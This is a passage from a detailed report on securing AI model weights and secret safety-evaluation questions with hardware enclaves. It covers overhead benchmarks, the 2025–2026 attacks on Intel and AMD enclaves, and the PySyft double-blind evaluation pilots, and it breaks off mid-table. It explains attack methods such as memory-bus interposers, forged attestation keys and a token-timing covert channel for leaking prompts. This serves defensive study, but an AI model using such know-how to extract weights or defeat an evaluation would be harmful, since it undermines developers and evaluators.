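The 2025 guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic shows how a developer could combine these parts. It assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the server and its network. The design has three components: an inference service that runs the model, a procedure for encrypting the model beforehand, and a build environment that produces the enclave's software.

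The inference service has one program inside the enclave and others outside it. The outside programs start the enclave, fetch encrypted files and pass messages through a single channel. The program inside is a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets, because anyone who gets its file could reverse-engineer it. The model's architecture arrives encrypted along with the weights, so the same loader can run many models and reviewers don't have to check it again for each one.

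The developer and the users both need to review the loader, the developer to check that it can't send out weights and the users to check that it can't send out prompts. The guide recommends either sharing the source code among the parties or publishing it. The loader also needs careful programming, because an attacker outside the enclave can send it malformed data. If a bug lets the attacker take control of the loader this way, memory encryption won't help, because the attacker's code is then running inside the enclave.

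The developer encrypts the model's weights and sets the key service to release the key only to enclaves whose measurements are on an approved list. If someone discovers a flaw in an old version of the loader, the developer has to remove that version's measurement from the list. Otherwise, an attacker could start the old version, pass attestation, receive the key and use the flaw to take the weights.

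The build environment is an attractive target because anyone who controls it can add code to the enclave before its first measurement. The guide describes a 2016 security talk about a build environment that downloaded its enclave build tools from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection. An attacker on the network could have added malware to the tools. A reproducible build helps only if someone else repeats it with clean tools, because everyone who uses the same compromised compiler will get the same compromised file.

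The guide describes principles and doesn't report a working system. Engineers who build one may find attestation the hardest part. *Confidential Computing in 2026*, Cyberus Technology's summary of a report based partly on industry interviews, lists attestation among the hardest features to implement correctly, particularly across several clouds. Cyberus also lists processor flaws as a problem, and researchers have broken several kinds of enclave.

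For models that need SL4 or SL5, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing once it is available, as Irregular, the new name of Pattern Labs, points out. According to the guide, RAND asks for the following:

- The enclave has protections against physical attacks.
- The enclave generates the key that encrypts the weights and stores it inside.
- The developer specifies the enclave's code in advance, has it audited and signs it. The audit confirms that the code doesn't leak the weights and uses them only as the work requires.

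The requirement for audited code seems achievable with a small loader and reproducible builds. Storing the key inside the enclave is harder because a restart can erase it. The biggest gap is physical protection, which chip makers don't promise for current AI accelerators. At SL5, RAND also recommends having a team of experts search for unknown flaws in every component that protects the weights, which would include the enclave's hardware and software.

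Training an SL4 or SL5 model inside an enclave from the start, as the guide suggests, could also keep its weights secret from the developer's own staff. Asad and Grunseid found that the protection slowed training by 10 to 13 percent on eight B200s, another Blackwell GPU.

### What ordinary inference costs

Published estimates of the overhead of running a model in a GPU enclave range from about 1 percent to more than 60 percent. Some come from companies that would benefit from a low figure. NVIDIA claims 98 percent of normal performance in the headline of its post, but the losses in its results average about 4 percent and reach 7.5 percent. Trask and colleagues put the overhead of double-blind evaluation below 5 percent, citing a 2023 NVIDIA post rather than a measurement from their trial.

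| Test | Who ran it | Hardware and model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | The chip maker | B300; 397 billion parameters | 1 to 7.5% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Confidential.ai, a company in the field | B200; several models | 1 to 3% lower throughput when tuned; 34 to 39% for a small model on standard software |
| Yin and Wang | Phala, a company in the field | B300; several models | 1 to 28% lower throughput, depending on the task |
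| Schambach and colleagues | A university and two companies | H200; 8 billion parameters | Throughput overhead of 63% for single requests, 35% for batches of 64 |
| *OpenPcc* | The prototype's builders | H100; 8 billion parameters | Medians of 4% lower throughput and 7% longer wait for the first token |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | Researchers comparing processor and GPU enclaves | H100; Llama 2 models | 4 to 8% lower throughput |

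The test results are more consistent than they appear. A GPU calculates almost as fast with protection on as with it off. In Yin and Wang's test, a B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8 percent of its normal speed. The delays occur when the processor sends instructions or data to the GPU. According to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), tests on Hopper had already shown that these transfers were an important cause.

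To run a model on a GPU, the processor starts many small programs called kernels (unrelated to the kernel of an operating system). In Asad and Grunseid's tests, protection added about 12 microseconds to each start. They ran a model with 9 billion parameters on eight requests at a time. Each step, which produced one token per request, took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it. The extra 2.28 milliseconds closely match the delay from about 185 kernel starts.

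The delay depends on the number of starts and hardly at all on how much work each kernel does, so it slows small workloads by a larger percentage. If larger batches made the normal step take 20 milliseconds, the same 2.28 milliseconds would lengthen it by 11 percent. Software can also reduce the delay by recording a series of kernels and starting them with one instruction. In a synthetic test, Asad and Grunseid found that this technique reduced the ratio of protected to unprotected step time from 2.4 to 1.04.

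The way software copies data also affects speed. Serving programs normally copy finished tokens back to the processor while the GPU begins the next step. With protection on, the program must wait for the copy to pass through the bounce buffer, so the GPU sits idle. This reduced the throughput of Asad and Grunseid's 8-billion-parameter model by 34 to 39 percent. After they moved the waiting to a separate part of the program, the time per token returned to normal.

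Yin and Wang found a similar problem on the B300 with different software, where trying to overlap copying and calculation slowed the protected system. Turning off the overlap with one setting recovered 57 percent of the lost throughput. They ran most tests only once because they had limited time with the hardware, so the smaller differences they found are less reliable than the large ones.

Schambach and colleagues' high figures fit this explanation, since they used a small model, short prompts and a fast GPU. OpenPcc found a much smaller loss with a model of the same size. Part of the reason may be that OpenPcc's unprotected baseline already included delays from a network gateway, while Schambach and colleagues used compressed weights and software optimised for speed. A fixed delay causes a larger percentage loss on a faster system, which also makes newer GPUs seem worse. Yin and Wang report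 that the same workload lost about 10 percent on a slower Blackwell card and about 26 percent on a B300.

Encrypting the links between GPUs causes a separate slowdown, which grows with the share of time the GPUs spend exchanging results. Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 229 billion parameters on eight B200s and measured a slowdown of about 3 percent. On four, the slowdown was about 1.5 percent, and throughput was still 94 percent of that on eight. For answers of 256 tokens, the slowdown was about 14 percent, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while reading the prompt, and that step takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short.

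An evaluator can therefore reduce the slowdown by sending many questions at once, although questions that depend on earlier answers cannot be sent until those answers arrive. Recording the model's activations is likely to cause a larger slowdown, because it moves much more data out of the GPU.

Loading the model can take longer than the test itself. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 63 GB model into a protected B300 with standard software, and 8.4 seconds with a loader that prepared several encrypted channels in advance and used them in parallel. At those rates, a 2 TB model would take about two and a half hours with the standard software and about four and a half minutes with the faster loader.

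## How secure enclaves have been broken

An enclave protects a model only if nobody tampers with the machine, its timing and memory traffic reveal nothing useful, its firmware has no serious flaws, the chip's signing keys stay secret, and the approved program is sound. Researchers have found real cases of each condition failing.

### A cheap device on the memory bus

A server's processor exchanges data with its memory modules over a set of wires called the memory bus. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, showed years ago that someone who taps these wires can see which memory locations an enclave uses. The equipment needed to do this was thought to cost around $170,000. In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that used far cheaper devices called interposers, which are small circuit boards that sit between a memory module and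 its slot.

The table gives the costs and results that KU Leuven, SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* and The Hacker News (2025) reported for the three attacks. SGX is an older Intel enclave that protects a single program, and DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory. The last row covers a newer attack that needs no extra hardware.

| Attack | Who did it | Chips affected | Equipment cost | What they obtained |
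|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham universities | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Georgia Tech and Purdue University | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An attestation key from a fully trusted machine |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys, some from fully updated machines |
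| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (2026) | Chinese Academy of Sciences | AMD EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP | None | The root secret behind a chip's attestation keys |

The 2025 attacks exploit the way these processors encrypt memory. As long as the encryption key stays the same, the same data at the same address produce the same encrypted value. Suppose one location holds either "yes" or "no". An observer can't read the encrypted value but can see when it changes and when it changes back. If she learns which encrypted value means "yes", she can recognise it when it reappears. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the researchers built a dictionary matching encrypted values to their meanings for data with few possible values.

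A processor could prevent this by encrypting the same data differently each time it writes them. Intel's SGX chips for personal computers did so, but Intel discontinued that version, partly because it was slow (Sakurai 2026, *TEE Anchor*). Server chips would need new hardware to do the same, so Sakurai doesn't expect a robust fix soon.

Intel replied that it still considers physical attacks like TEE.fail out of scope. AMD took the same position and planned no firmware update, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers. *AMD SEV-SNP* (August 2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, states that the design trusts whoever hosts the machine not to attack it physically, and argues that the new attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave physical attacks out.

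Chip makers promise to protect enclaves from the cloud operator's software and remote administrators, and assume that nobody at the operator opens the server. Companies sell enclaves as protection against the operator, who has easier physical access to the machine than anyone else. The chip makers' position is consistent, but customers get less protection than this suggests.

### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than leaked memory

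Computers usually divide memory into pages of 4,096 bytes. A 2 TB model fills about 490 million of these, so an attacker who reads one page gets a tiny fraction of the weights. The attacker has to keep reading from the same machine to get the rest, and the memory key changes when the enclave restarts.

An attacker who has the attestation key from one genuine chip can get all the weights at once. He can sign a report identifying any computer as an enclave running the approved software. The report can contain the expected measurements, the developer's fresh nonce and a public key of his own, so it passes every check and the developer's key service sends him the key to the weights. The developer can't detect the forgery, because the report is her only evidence about the distant machine. Reproducible builds don't help, since the forged report contains the right build's measurements while the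 computer runs a different program.

According to the Ethereum forum post, the TEE.fail researchers forged an Intel TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's verification still gave the machine its highest trust level. A careful developer would have rejected those measurements, but a thief could just as easily have copied the approved ones into the forged report.

The researchers used the same keys to defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection without having to break the GPU. Asad and Grunseid explain that a remote user relies on reports from both the GPU and the processor's enclave, which handles the decrypted weights. If an attacker forges the processor's report, the weights can end up in ordinary memory on a machine with a genuine GPU, or the attacker can run the workload with no enclave protection at all.

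Pattern Labs and Anthropic list ways the GPU could fail, such as a flaw that lets the processor read the GPU's protected memory or switch its debugging tools back on. They present these as risks and don't report any actual attacks. Outsiders will find it hard to rule out such flaws while NVIDIA keeps most of the relevant code closed.

### Someone else's data centre and one's own

Suppose a developer sends encrypted weights to a rented data centre and releases the decryption key to any machine that passes attestation. A thief can buy a server with the same type of chip, extract its attestation key in his own workshop and pass off his machine as one of the data centre's, all without entering the building. Sakurai treats this as the main threat. The thief also needs the encrypted weights, but anyone who can copy files from the operator's storage can get those.

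The developer can make this harder by accepting reports only from chips she knows are in the data centre. The chip maker's certificates tie each attestation key to one chip, so a key from the thief's own server no longer works. He needs a key from a listed machine, which means bribing a technician or breaking in. An operator that wants the weights needs to do neither, because it already has access to the machines.

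The same flaw in the memory encryption matters much less in a building that the developer guards. The developer's own staff control who can reach the servers, and the developer can register each chip when it arrives. Its key service can then reject all other chips and any request from outside the building. An attacker would have to get past the guards, cameras and locked racks to fit an interposer. The enclave still stops a remote administrator or an intruder on the network from reading the weights.

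Someone could still fit an interposer or extract a chip's key before the server is delivered. Sakurai suggests that the owner reset the machine's attestation identity on delivery if the chip allows it, but otherwise leaves the owner to defend against supply-chain attacks.

If an evaluator sends secret questions to an enclave in the developer's own data centre, the guards there work for the company she wants to keep from reading them. Their presence makes the developer's weights safer but not her questions. A building run by a third party that neither side controls would protect her questions better, although both sides would then have to trust that party not to tamper with the machines.

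### Attacks without touching the machine

Many serious attacks don't require physical access, so guards are not enough. Cyberus Technology counted 58 publicly tracked flaws in Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP up to mid-2024. In 81 percent of them, the attack ran from the host machine into the protected virtual machine, the kind of attack enclaves exist to stop. Firmware accounted for 53 percent of the flaws.

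*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) lists several earlier flaws of this kind in AMD chips. CacheWarp let a malicious host return part of a protected machine to an earlier state, and EntrySign let attackers load their own microcode. AMD fixed both with updates that raise the version number in the attestation report, so a verifier can reject machines that lack them. A different flaw involves configuration tables that the host gives the protected machine at startup. The boot measurement doesn't cover these tables, and researchers showed in 2025 that a malicious host could use them to run its own code inside the machine without changing the measurement.

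Attackers can also use side channels. The hypervisor decides when a protected machine runs, and it may be able to observe power use, performance counters and changes in encrypted memory. Shen and Qin list CipherSteal, which recovers the inputs to a neural network in an enclave, such as an evaluator's questions. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists HyperTheft, which extracted model weights in a similar way in 2024. AMD has since added a feature called ciphertext hiding, which prevents host software from seeing encrypted memory. The TEE.fail attack got around it by reading the memory bus.

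Attackers have also used side channels to obtain signing keys. *SGAxe* used a flaw in Intel processors to recover a key that protected the stored secrets of Intel's signing enclave. This broke SGX attestation without an interposer.

The attack that Shen and Qin published in May 2026 is more worrying for developers who rely on version checks. AMD designed SEV-SNP so that an attacker who takes over old firmware can't impersonate new firmware. The chip holds a root secret S. In simplified form, firmware with security version v receives a secret Kᵥ made by hashing S repeatedly:

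Kᵥ = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(S)

The chip hashes a value 245 times to make version 10's secret and 244 times to make version 11's. Anyone with version 11's secret can hash it once more to get version 10's, but can't work backward from version 10's because a hash can't be reversed. A thief who breaks version 10 can therefore sign reports only as version 10 or older, so a developer who requires version 11 is safe from him.

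Shen and Qin recovered S itself from Milan processors using only software. With S, an attacker can compute the secret for every version and forge a report for firmware the chip isn't running. The attacker needs full control of the host machine, which a cloud operator's administrators have. The attack starts from a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021 without technical details. The faulty code is in the chip's permanent boot memory, so AMD can't replace it.

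AMD published an advisory about the first stage of the attack. About the second stage, it replied that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack depends on the flaw disclosed earlier. AMD seems to overlook that the updates for that flaw protect attestation only while S stays secret. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so a developer can avoid it by refusing that generation of chips.

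### Faults in the approved program and what reviewers can find

Even a chip with no flaws can't make a flawed program secure. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish systemic risks, which come with the enclave technology, from introduced risks, which developers create when they build on it. For example, if an enclave program doesn't properly check the identity of the key service, an attacker on the host could intercept and alter messages between the two. Developers can have their own code reviewed for such mistakes, but they can't fix a flaw in an AMD processor.

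Google's Private AI Compute, a service that runs Gemini models on requests from people's phones, shows how much such a review can establish. Google hired NCC Group to examine it in 2025. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, report that ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work:

- 21 on the overall design
- 20 on encryption and attestation
- 44 on selected components, including the server that receives requests
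- 15 on the public report

The reviewers found 11 issues and rated three of them medium, four low and four informational. Two of the medium issues could let an attacker exhaust a server's memory. The third was a timing side channel that might link a request to the person who sent it. Google said it was working on the findings, and that having many simultaneous users made it hard to link requests to people this way. The reviewers also noticed a fragile function that would report success if no attestation had succeeded. This shouldn't happen in normal use, but a bug elsewhere could trigger it.

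The review left out the phone apps and the AMD SEV-SNP platform that Google's enclaves run on, so it can't show whether the service would survive any of the attacks on AMD chips described above. The consultants checked more than 370 connections to other Google services only lightly. They watched a Google employee's shared screen to confirm that crashed programs didn't save users' data. They couldn't confirm the claim in Google's documents that only three programs handle readable user data. At the time, outside auditors needed Google's permission and access to its internal systems to verify which software was running.

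Anderson and colleagues concluded that Google had robustly limited the risk of exposing users' data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". A single dishonest administrator shouldn't be able to read a request, but the company could, because it makes the AI chips and runs the central system that the other servers use to check which machines are genuine. An evaluator who tested a Gemini model on a system like this would be well protected from Google's individual employees but not from its management.

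Google says that an external auditor "validated" that the design met strict guidelines, but that sentence doesn't mention what the review excluded. The full report is more useful because the consultants explain what they had to take on trust.

### Defences and their limits

A developer can set a minimum firmware version and have the key service refuse machines running older firmware. This is the standard defence against published flaws, and Cyberus calls regular updates a prerequisite for using enclaves. A minimum version does not protect against flaws that only the attacker knows about, and it fails if the attacker has stolen a chip's root secret or a key from a fully updated machine.

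Chip makers can revoke a stolen key's certificate, and verifiers who check the revocation list will then reject it. But someone has to discover the theft first, and a forged attestation report looks the same as a real one. Sakurai adds that a chip maker may take time to act after being told that a machine is compromised. A developer or cloud company that keeps its own list of approved machines can remove one immediately. Neither step recovers weights that the thief already has.

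To hide traffic patterns, software can pad messages to a fixed size and send them at regular intervals. Anderson and colleagues found that Private AI Compute didn't pad its messages, so an observer could work out the length of each request and answer. In a safety test, an operator who saw only the encrypted answers might use their lengths to estimate how often the model refused, because models often refuse dangerous requests in a sentence or two and answer other requests at length. Padding every answer to the longest allowed length would prevent this, but it uses more bandwidth and doesn't hide what the enclave deliberately releases, such as a score.

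Physical guarding is the main defence against interposers, but a remote developer needs to know that the machine is in the guarded building. Ordinary attestation shows which chip signed a report, but not where the chip is. The table, based on Sakurai's account, compares five ways to add this information. Sakurai works for a Japanese company in the field and designed the fifth.

| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Chips covered | Main drawback |
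|---|---|---|---|
| VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | AMD | Seems to be open only to cloud companies |
| Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel | Depends on Intel's own identifiers and software |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through an additional security module | Machines with such a module | The module is one more thing to attack, and each check takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds |
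| Proof of Cloud | A group of independent organisations with a shared register | Chips with a readable identity number | Registration can require witnesses on site, and additions need a majority vote |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages the machine | Intel, AMD and Arm | Relies entirely on that organisation's guards |

In TEE Anchor, the organisation signs a certificate containing the chip's identity number, and the developer checks that this number matches the one in the attestation report or the chip maker's certificate. This check stops a thief from using a key taken from his own server, but not one taken from a certified machine. The check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. Sakurai tested the Arm version only on emulated hardware.

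Shen and Qin also note that VLEK relies on the chip's ordinary attestation key for secure delivery, so a cloud company that uses VLEK on Milan may be exposed to the flaw they found.

Proof of Cloud requires the most from its members, but it may suit evaluations best, because an evaluator might trust several independent organisations that have sent someone to inspect the machines. With the other methods, the developer or the cloud company vouches for its own machines, and the evaluator may have no reason to believe either.

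### Are enclaves worth using?

The case for enclaves is that they reduce the number of people who can access the weights. Administrator rights on the host are no longer enough to read them, and a thief needs a firmware flaw, a side channel or physical access. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, calls enclaves critical to modern cloud computing because they separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data, but adds that "of course, they have vulnerabilities". Consistent with this view, RAND recommends enclaves at its higher security levels but also asks for guards, output limits and other layers.

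Critics object mostly to what companies promise. Wombatech (2025) reports that the 2025 attacks raised questions about exaggerated promises and about misconceptions among businesses that use enclaves. Researchers can also overstate enclaves' security. Schambach and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they designed their system to withstand an attacker who probes its memory, but it relies on Intel TDX, which the TEE.fail attack had already broken by probing memory.

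The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, sets the goal of making access to an enclave "not an economically or logically viable attack", in a passage that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote. That goal is harder to meet for AI models than for a hospital's records or a bank's daily transactions, where the gain from using a technician with an interposer may not be worth the risk. Spending $1,000 on equipment to steal a model that cost $78 million to train is well worth the money, even with a large bribe added. RAND assumes that SL4 attackers have $10 million per operation.

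The two sides disagree less than they seem to. An enclave is worth having if the developer trusts the company that owns the building but not everyone who works for it. It is still a poor reason to send valuable weights to a company that the developer wouldn't otherwise trust with them.

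## Testing a private model with private questions

A secure enclave stops a machine's operator from reading what a customer runs on it. Testing a private model with private questions puts two customers on the same machine, and each also needs protection from the other. If the evaluator's program copied the model's weights into its results, the evaluator would receive the model even though the enclave had encrypted its memory as usual. Preventing this requires a procedure inside the enclave that both parties have agreed to.

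### Why evaluators hide their questions

A test is less informative if the model has trained on the test's questions, which is called contamination. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10 percent of unfamiliar prompts. If half of a test's prompts have leaked into its training data, and training has taught it to refuse those, the test will show a rate of only 5 percent. Trask and colleagues cite 2026 research that found contamination inflates scores, and inflates them more when more material has leaked or the model is larger.

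*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives two more reasons to keep evaluations secret. Questions about subjects such as cyberattacks can contain dangerous information, and a developer that knows how an evaluator scores answers can build its model to satisfy the scoring method. The paper also notes that OpenAI's o3 model took only the "semi-private" version of the ARC-AGI puzzle test, because a fully secret set would have had to pass through OpenAI's own interface.

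They define the problem with sets. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E what the evaluator needs from the owner. Likewise, let P_E be what the evaluator wants to keep private and R_M what the owner needs from her. A mutual privacy problem exists if neither overlap is empty:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

In a safety test, the evaluator needs to run the owner's secret weights, and the owner needs to know that the evaluator's secret program won't steal them. Bucknall and colleagues count assurances as a form of information, which suggests a solution. The owner doesn't have to read the program if he can get a reliable assurance about what it does, and the evaluator doesn't have to hold the weights if she can get the model's answers and be sure where they came from.

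A developer can still cheat on a secret test by trying many variants of a model and publishing only the top scorer. Trask and colleagues mention a leading laboratory that did this on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, with 27 private variants. But an evaluator who has to approve every run can at least count the attempts and publish the number.

### Two customers in one enclave

Cryptographers illustrate the basic idea with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts two numbers, announces which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Each millionaire reads the program, checks through attestation that the enclave is running it, and sends in a number. (Cryptography can also solve this problem without an enclave.)

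This works because both millionaires can read the whole program. In a test of a language model, however, the developer's inference code reveals the architecture, and the evaluator's code may reveal how she grades answers, so each side has to approve code that the other wants to keep private. The table lists what could go wrong and the usual protection against it.

| Danger | Who is harmed | Protection |
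|---|---|---|
| The cloud operator reads the enclave's memory | Both | Memory encryption and attestation |
| The developer's code sends the questions out | Evaluator | Code review; no way to send messages from inside |
| The evaluator's code puts the weights in its results | Developer | Code review; limits on what the code can read and return |
| The developer loads a different model from the one customers use | Evaluator and the public | A hash of the weights, compared with the public service |
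| Someone invents the result | The other side and the public | A result signed inside the enclave |

An enclave by itself deals only with the first danger.

### From a mock model to shutdown

PySyft is open-source software for running code on data that belongs to someone else. OpenMined, the non-profit that develops it, has worked on it since 2017. According to *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, an early project that ended in November 2023 installed it at the video site DailyMotion and at LinkedIn, and gave four outside researchers access. For double-blind tests, PySyft runs inside the enclave and handles the requests and approvals. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure roughly as follows:

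1. The developer and the evaluator agree to run a test. One of them starts an enclave, usually at a cloud company, and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation report and checks it independently.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side uploads a mock version of its secret. The mock model accepts the same inputs as the real one and returns outputs in the same form, but its content is fabricated. The mock questions are invented too. Each side downloads the other's mock and writes its code against it.
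4. Each side sends its real code and its weights or questions through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. It can redact parts of the code.
5. Each side reads the visible parts of the other's code, along with the enclave's confirmation that the redacted parts use only permitted operations. Nothing runs until both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side the two agreed on, or to both.
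7. The host shuts the enclave down, which destroys the key to its memory.

The mocks let the evaluator find mismatches without using up a secret question, such as when her program expects one answer per question and the model returns a list of five. If the model has a standard interface, the developer can simply name that interface.

In this version, the weights and questions may already be inside the enclave while people are still reviewing code. In an earlier trial in 2024, they were loaded only after both sides had approved everything. The earlier order seems safer because a flaw in the enclave's software has less time to expose them.

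Approval is also weak protection if the software doesn't confine the approved code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (May 2026) warned that PySyft 0.9.5 and earlier ran approved code inside the server's process, without proper isolation and without checking it for dangerous operations. An attacker who got a malicious function past a reviewer could take over the server, which in a double-blind test would have both sides' secrets in memory. The 2026 pilot used version 0.10, which is newer than the versions in the warning.

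### Hidden code that can only do arithmetic

The redactions are possible because even very secret code consists of ordinary steps. A language model's architecture may be valuable, but each layer multiplies and adds tables of numbers, using functions from open-source libraries such as PyTorch or JAX. The developer wants to hide the number and order of these steps and the size of the tables.

So the enclave can check the hidden code on behalf of the developer's counterpart. It compares every function the code calls with an allow-list of functions that only calculate, and the check fails if the code calls anything else. A tool called syft-restrict does this as part of PySyft's submission process. The table shows an example.

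| Step in the hidden code | Why someone might include it | On the allow-list? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two tables of numbers | To apply a layer's weights | Yes |
| Add two tables | To combine results | Yes |
| Open a network connection | To send questions to the developer | No |
| Write a file | To leave questions where another program can collect them | No |
| Run a piece of text as code | To disguise any of the above | No |

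The last row is easy to overlook. A Python program can assemble a function's name while it runs, so a check that only searches the source code for suspicious names would miss it. An allow-list has to ban such techniques altogether.

The evaluator's hidden code is harder to restrict, because it is designed to return a result to her. For example, a function that adds zero to the weights and returns the sum uses only arithmetic, but it would give her the model. Trask and colleagues therefore say that the allow-list for her code must also exclude operations that leak the developer's property. It is probably simpler to run the model as a separate program that accepts and returns text, so that her code has no access to the weights.

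The size of the result also limits how much a dishonest program can leak. If the enclave releases only the number of correct answers out of 500, that number can take 501 values and so carries about 9 bits. If it releases 1,000 answers of 1,200 characters each, the program has 1.2 megabytes in which to hide information. That is less than a millionth of the size of a 2 TB model, but more than enough to describe the model's architecture.

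The method is also hard to use with leading models. Their developers write many of their own low-level functions for speed, and may consider those functions secret. A model that depends on them doesn't pass the check, and rewriting it with public functions takes a lot of work. The 2026 pilot ran into this problem.

### The 2024 trial

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a first attempt at such a test by OpenMined, with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The team wanted to find out whether two organisations could agree on a computation and run it, so they used public material rather than real secrets. They used GPT-2, an old model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio in place of the institute's questions.

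Anthropic and the institute each set up a small cluster of servers to hold its files. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, on an AMD processor with SEV-SNP and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Both sides had to change their firewall rules so the three systems could connect. A researcher wrote the test using the mock files and submitted it with policies on how the code could use each side's assets. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code, and a shared log recorded every action. The real files then went to the enclave, which ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

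Writing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. The machines took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4 percent, including the time to move the files. People took the other 27 minutes, even though the computation used only five rows of unimportant data. Lawyers and security teams would presumably take far longer with a real model.

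The trial left out the hardest part, which is hiding the model's architecture from the researcher. The researcher could see all of GPT-2's architecture, which didn't matter because it was public, but the developer of a private model would have refused to show it. Participants also complained that the process showed them too much technical detail. They wanted something like the padlock in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without listing the certificates.

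### Gemini in Google's own cloud

On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum) announced a test in which both sides had real secrets. Trask and colleagues describe the test in the accompanying technical paper. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI tested it first, with prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate reserve. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own private prompts, designed to elicit harmful content in Singapore's context.

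The enclave was a confidential virtual machine at Google Cloud, with Intel TDX on the processor and a single H100 GPU. After it started, Google sent it the uncompressed weights. Google's own serving program loaded them and exchanged messages with the rest of the software through a connection inside the machine.

The companies that wrote the AILuminate prompts had signed strict non-disclosure agreements, and the prompts weren't widely shared even within the working groups behind the benchmark. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff judge them. A diagram in the paper shows only overall scores leaving the enclave, but AVERI evidently received the full text of the answers. That does Google little harm, since any paying customer gets the same kind of text.

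Even a description of the equipment can reveal information about a model's size. An H100 has 80 GB of memory. If the whole model was in that memory at two bytes per weight, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite has fewer than 40 billion weights. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) point out in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that developers often treat such details as secrets. Google must have decided that disclosing this one was acceptable.

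McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil sells enclave services, also report better evidence on speed than the pilot's paper, which took its figure of a less than 5 percent slowdown from NVIDIA. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, used Tinfoil's system to run GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs. With protection on, ordinary inference was 6.7 percent slower in one test and 11.1 percent slower in another. Recording the model's internals raised the slowdown to between 33 and 38 percent. None of these slowdowns is a serious problem for a test with a few thousand questions. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now the human work of legal agreements and code review.

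Neither the paper nor the announcements by Google and OpenMined give a score for Gemini or the number of prompts. Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the paper for "methodology and findings", but the paper contains no findings about the model. The pilot is evidence that the procedure can be carried out, but it provides no evidence about whether Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gives out instructions for making weapons.

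The paper admits three gaps:

- Gemini used proprietary functions, and rewriting it with public ones would have taken too much engineering. As a result, AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and the enclave couldn't check all of it against an allow-list. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.
- Outsiders couldn't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system. Google publishes the source code and the expected measurements, and an outside party has validated the build process, but each build uses private signing keys that others don't have.
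- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

The gap in the code review is the most serious. The allow-list was supposed to assure AVERI that the code it couldn't read wouldn't send its prompts to Google. Without a complete check, AVERI had to rely on the enclave's other restrictions and on Google's assurances. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several flaws, found before launch and since fixed by Meta, that compromised the privacy of WhatsApp's enclave service. It concludes that any unmeasured input or missing check can become a vulnerability.

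Code without network access could still signal to an accomplice outside. The host machine can't read the data passing between the processor and the GPU, but it may be able to detect when data passes. A dishonest serving program could therefore send one bit per token by slightly delaying some tokens and not others. A 200-character prompt can be compressed to perhaps 400 bits, so a 500-token answer would be long enough to transmit all of it. AVERI couldn't have ruled this out by reading the code, though nothing in the published accounts suggests that Google did it, and it would have been an odd risk to take for one small benchmark.

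### How cryptographic the guarantee was

Trask and colleagues write that their method gives "cryptographic guarantees" that the evaluator's prompts don't reach the model's owner. Elsewhere, they more carefully state the underlying assumption that an enclave protects its users if the cloud operator and the chip maker don't collude. In this pilot, the cloud operator was also the company AVERI was hiding its prompts from. The table shows who was responsible for each part.

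| Part of the pilot | Who supplied it or vouched for it |
|---|---|
| Building and host machine | Google |
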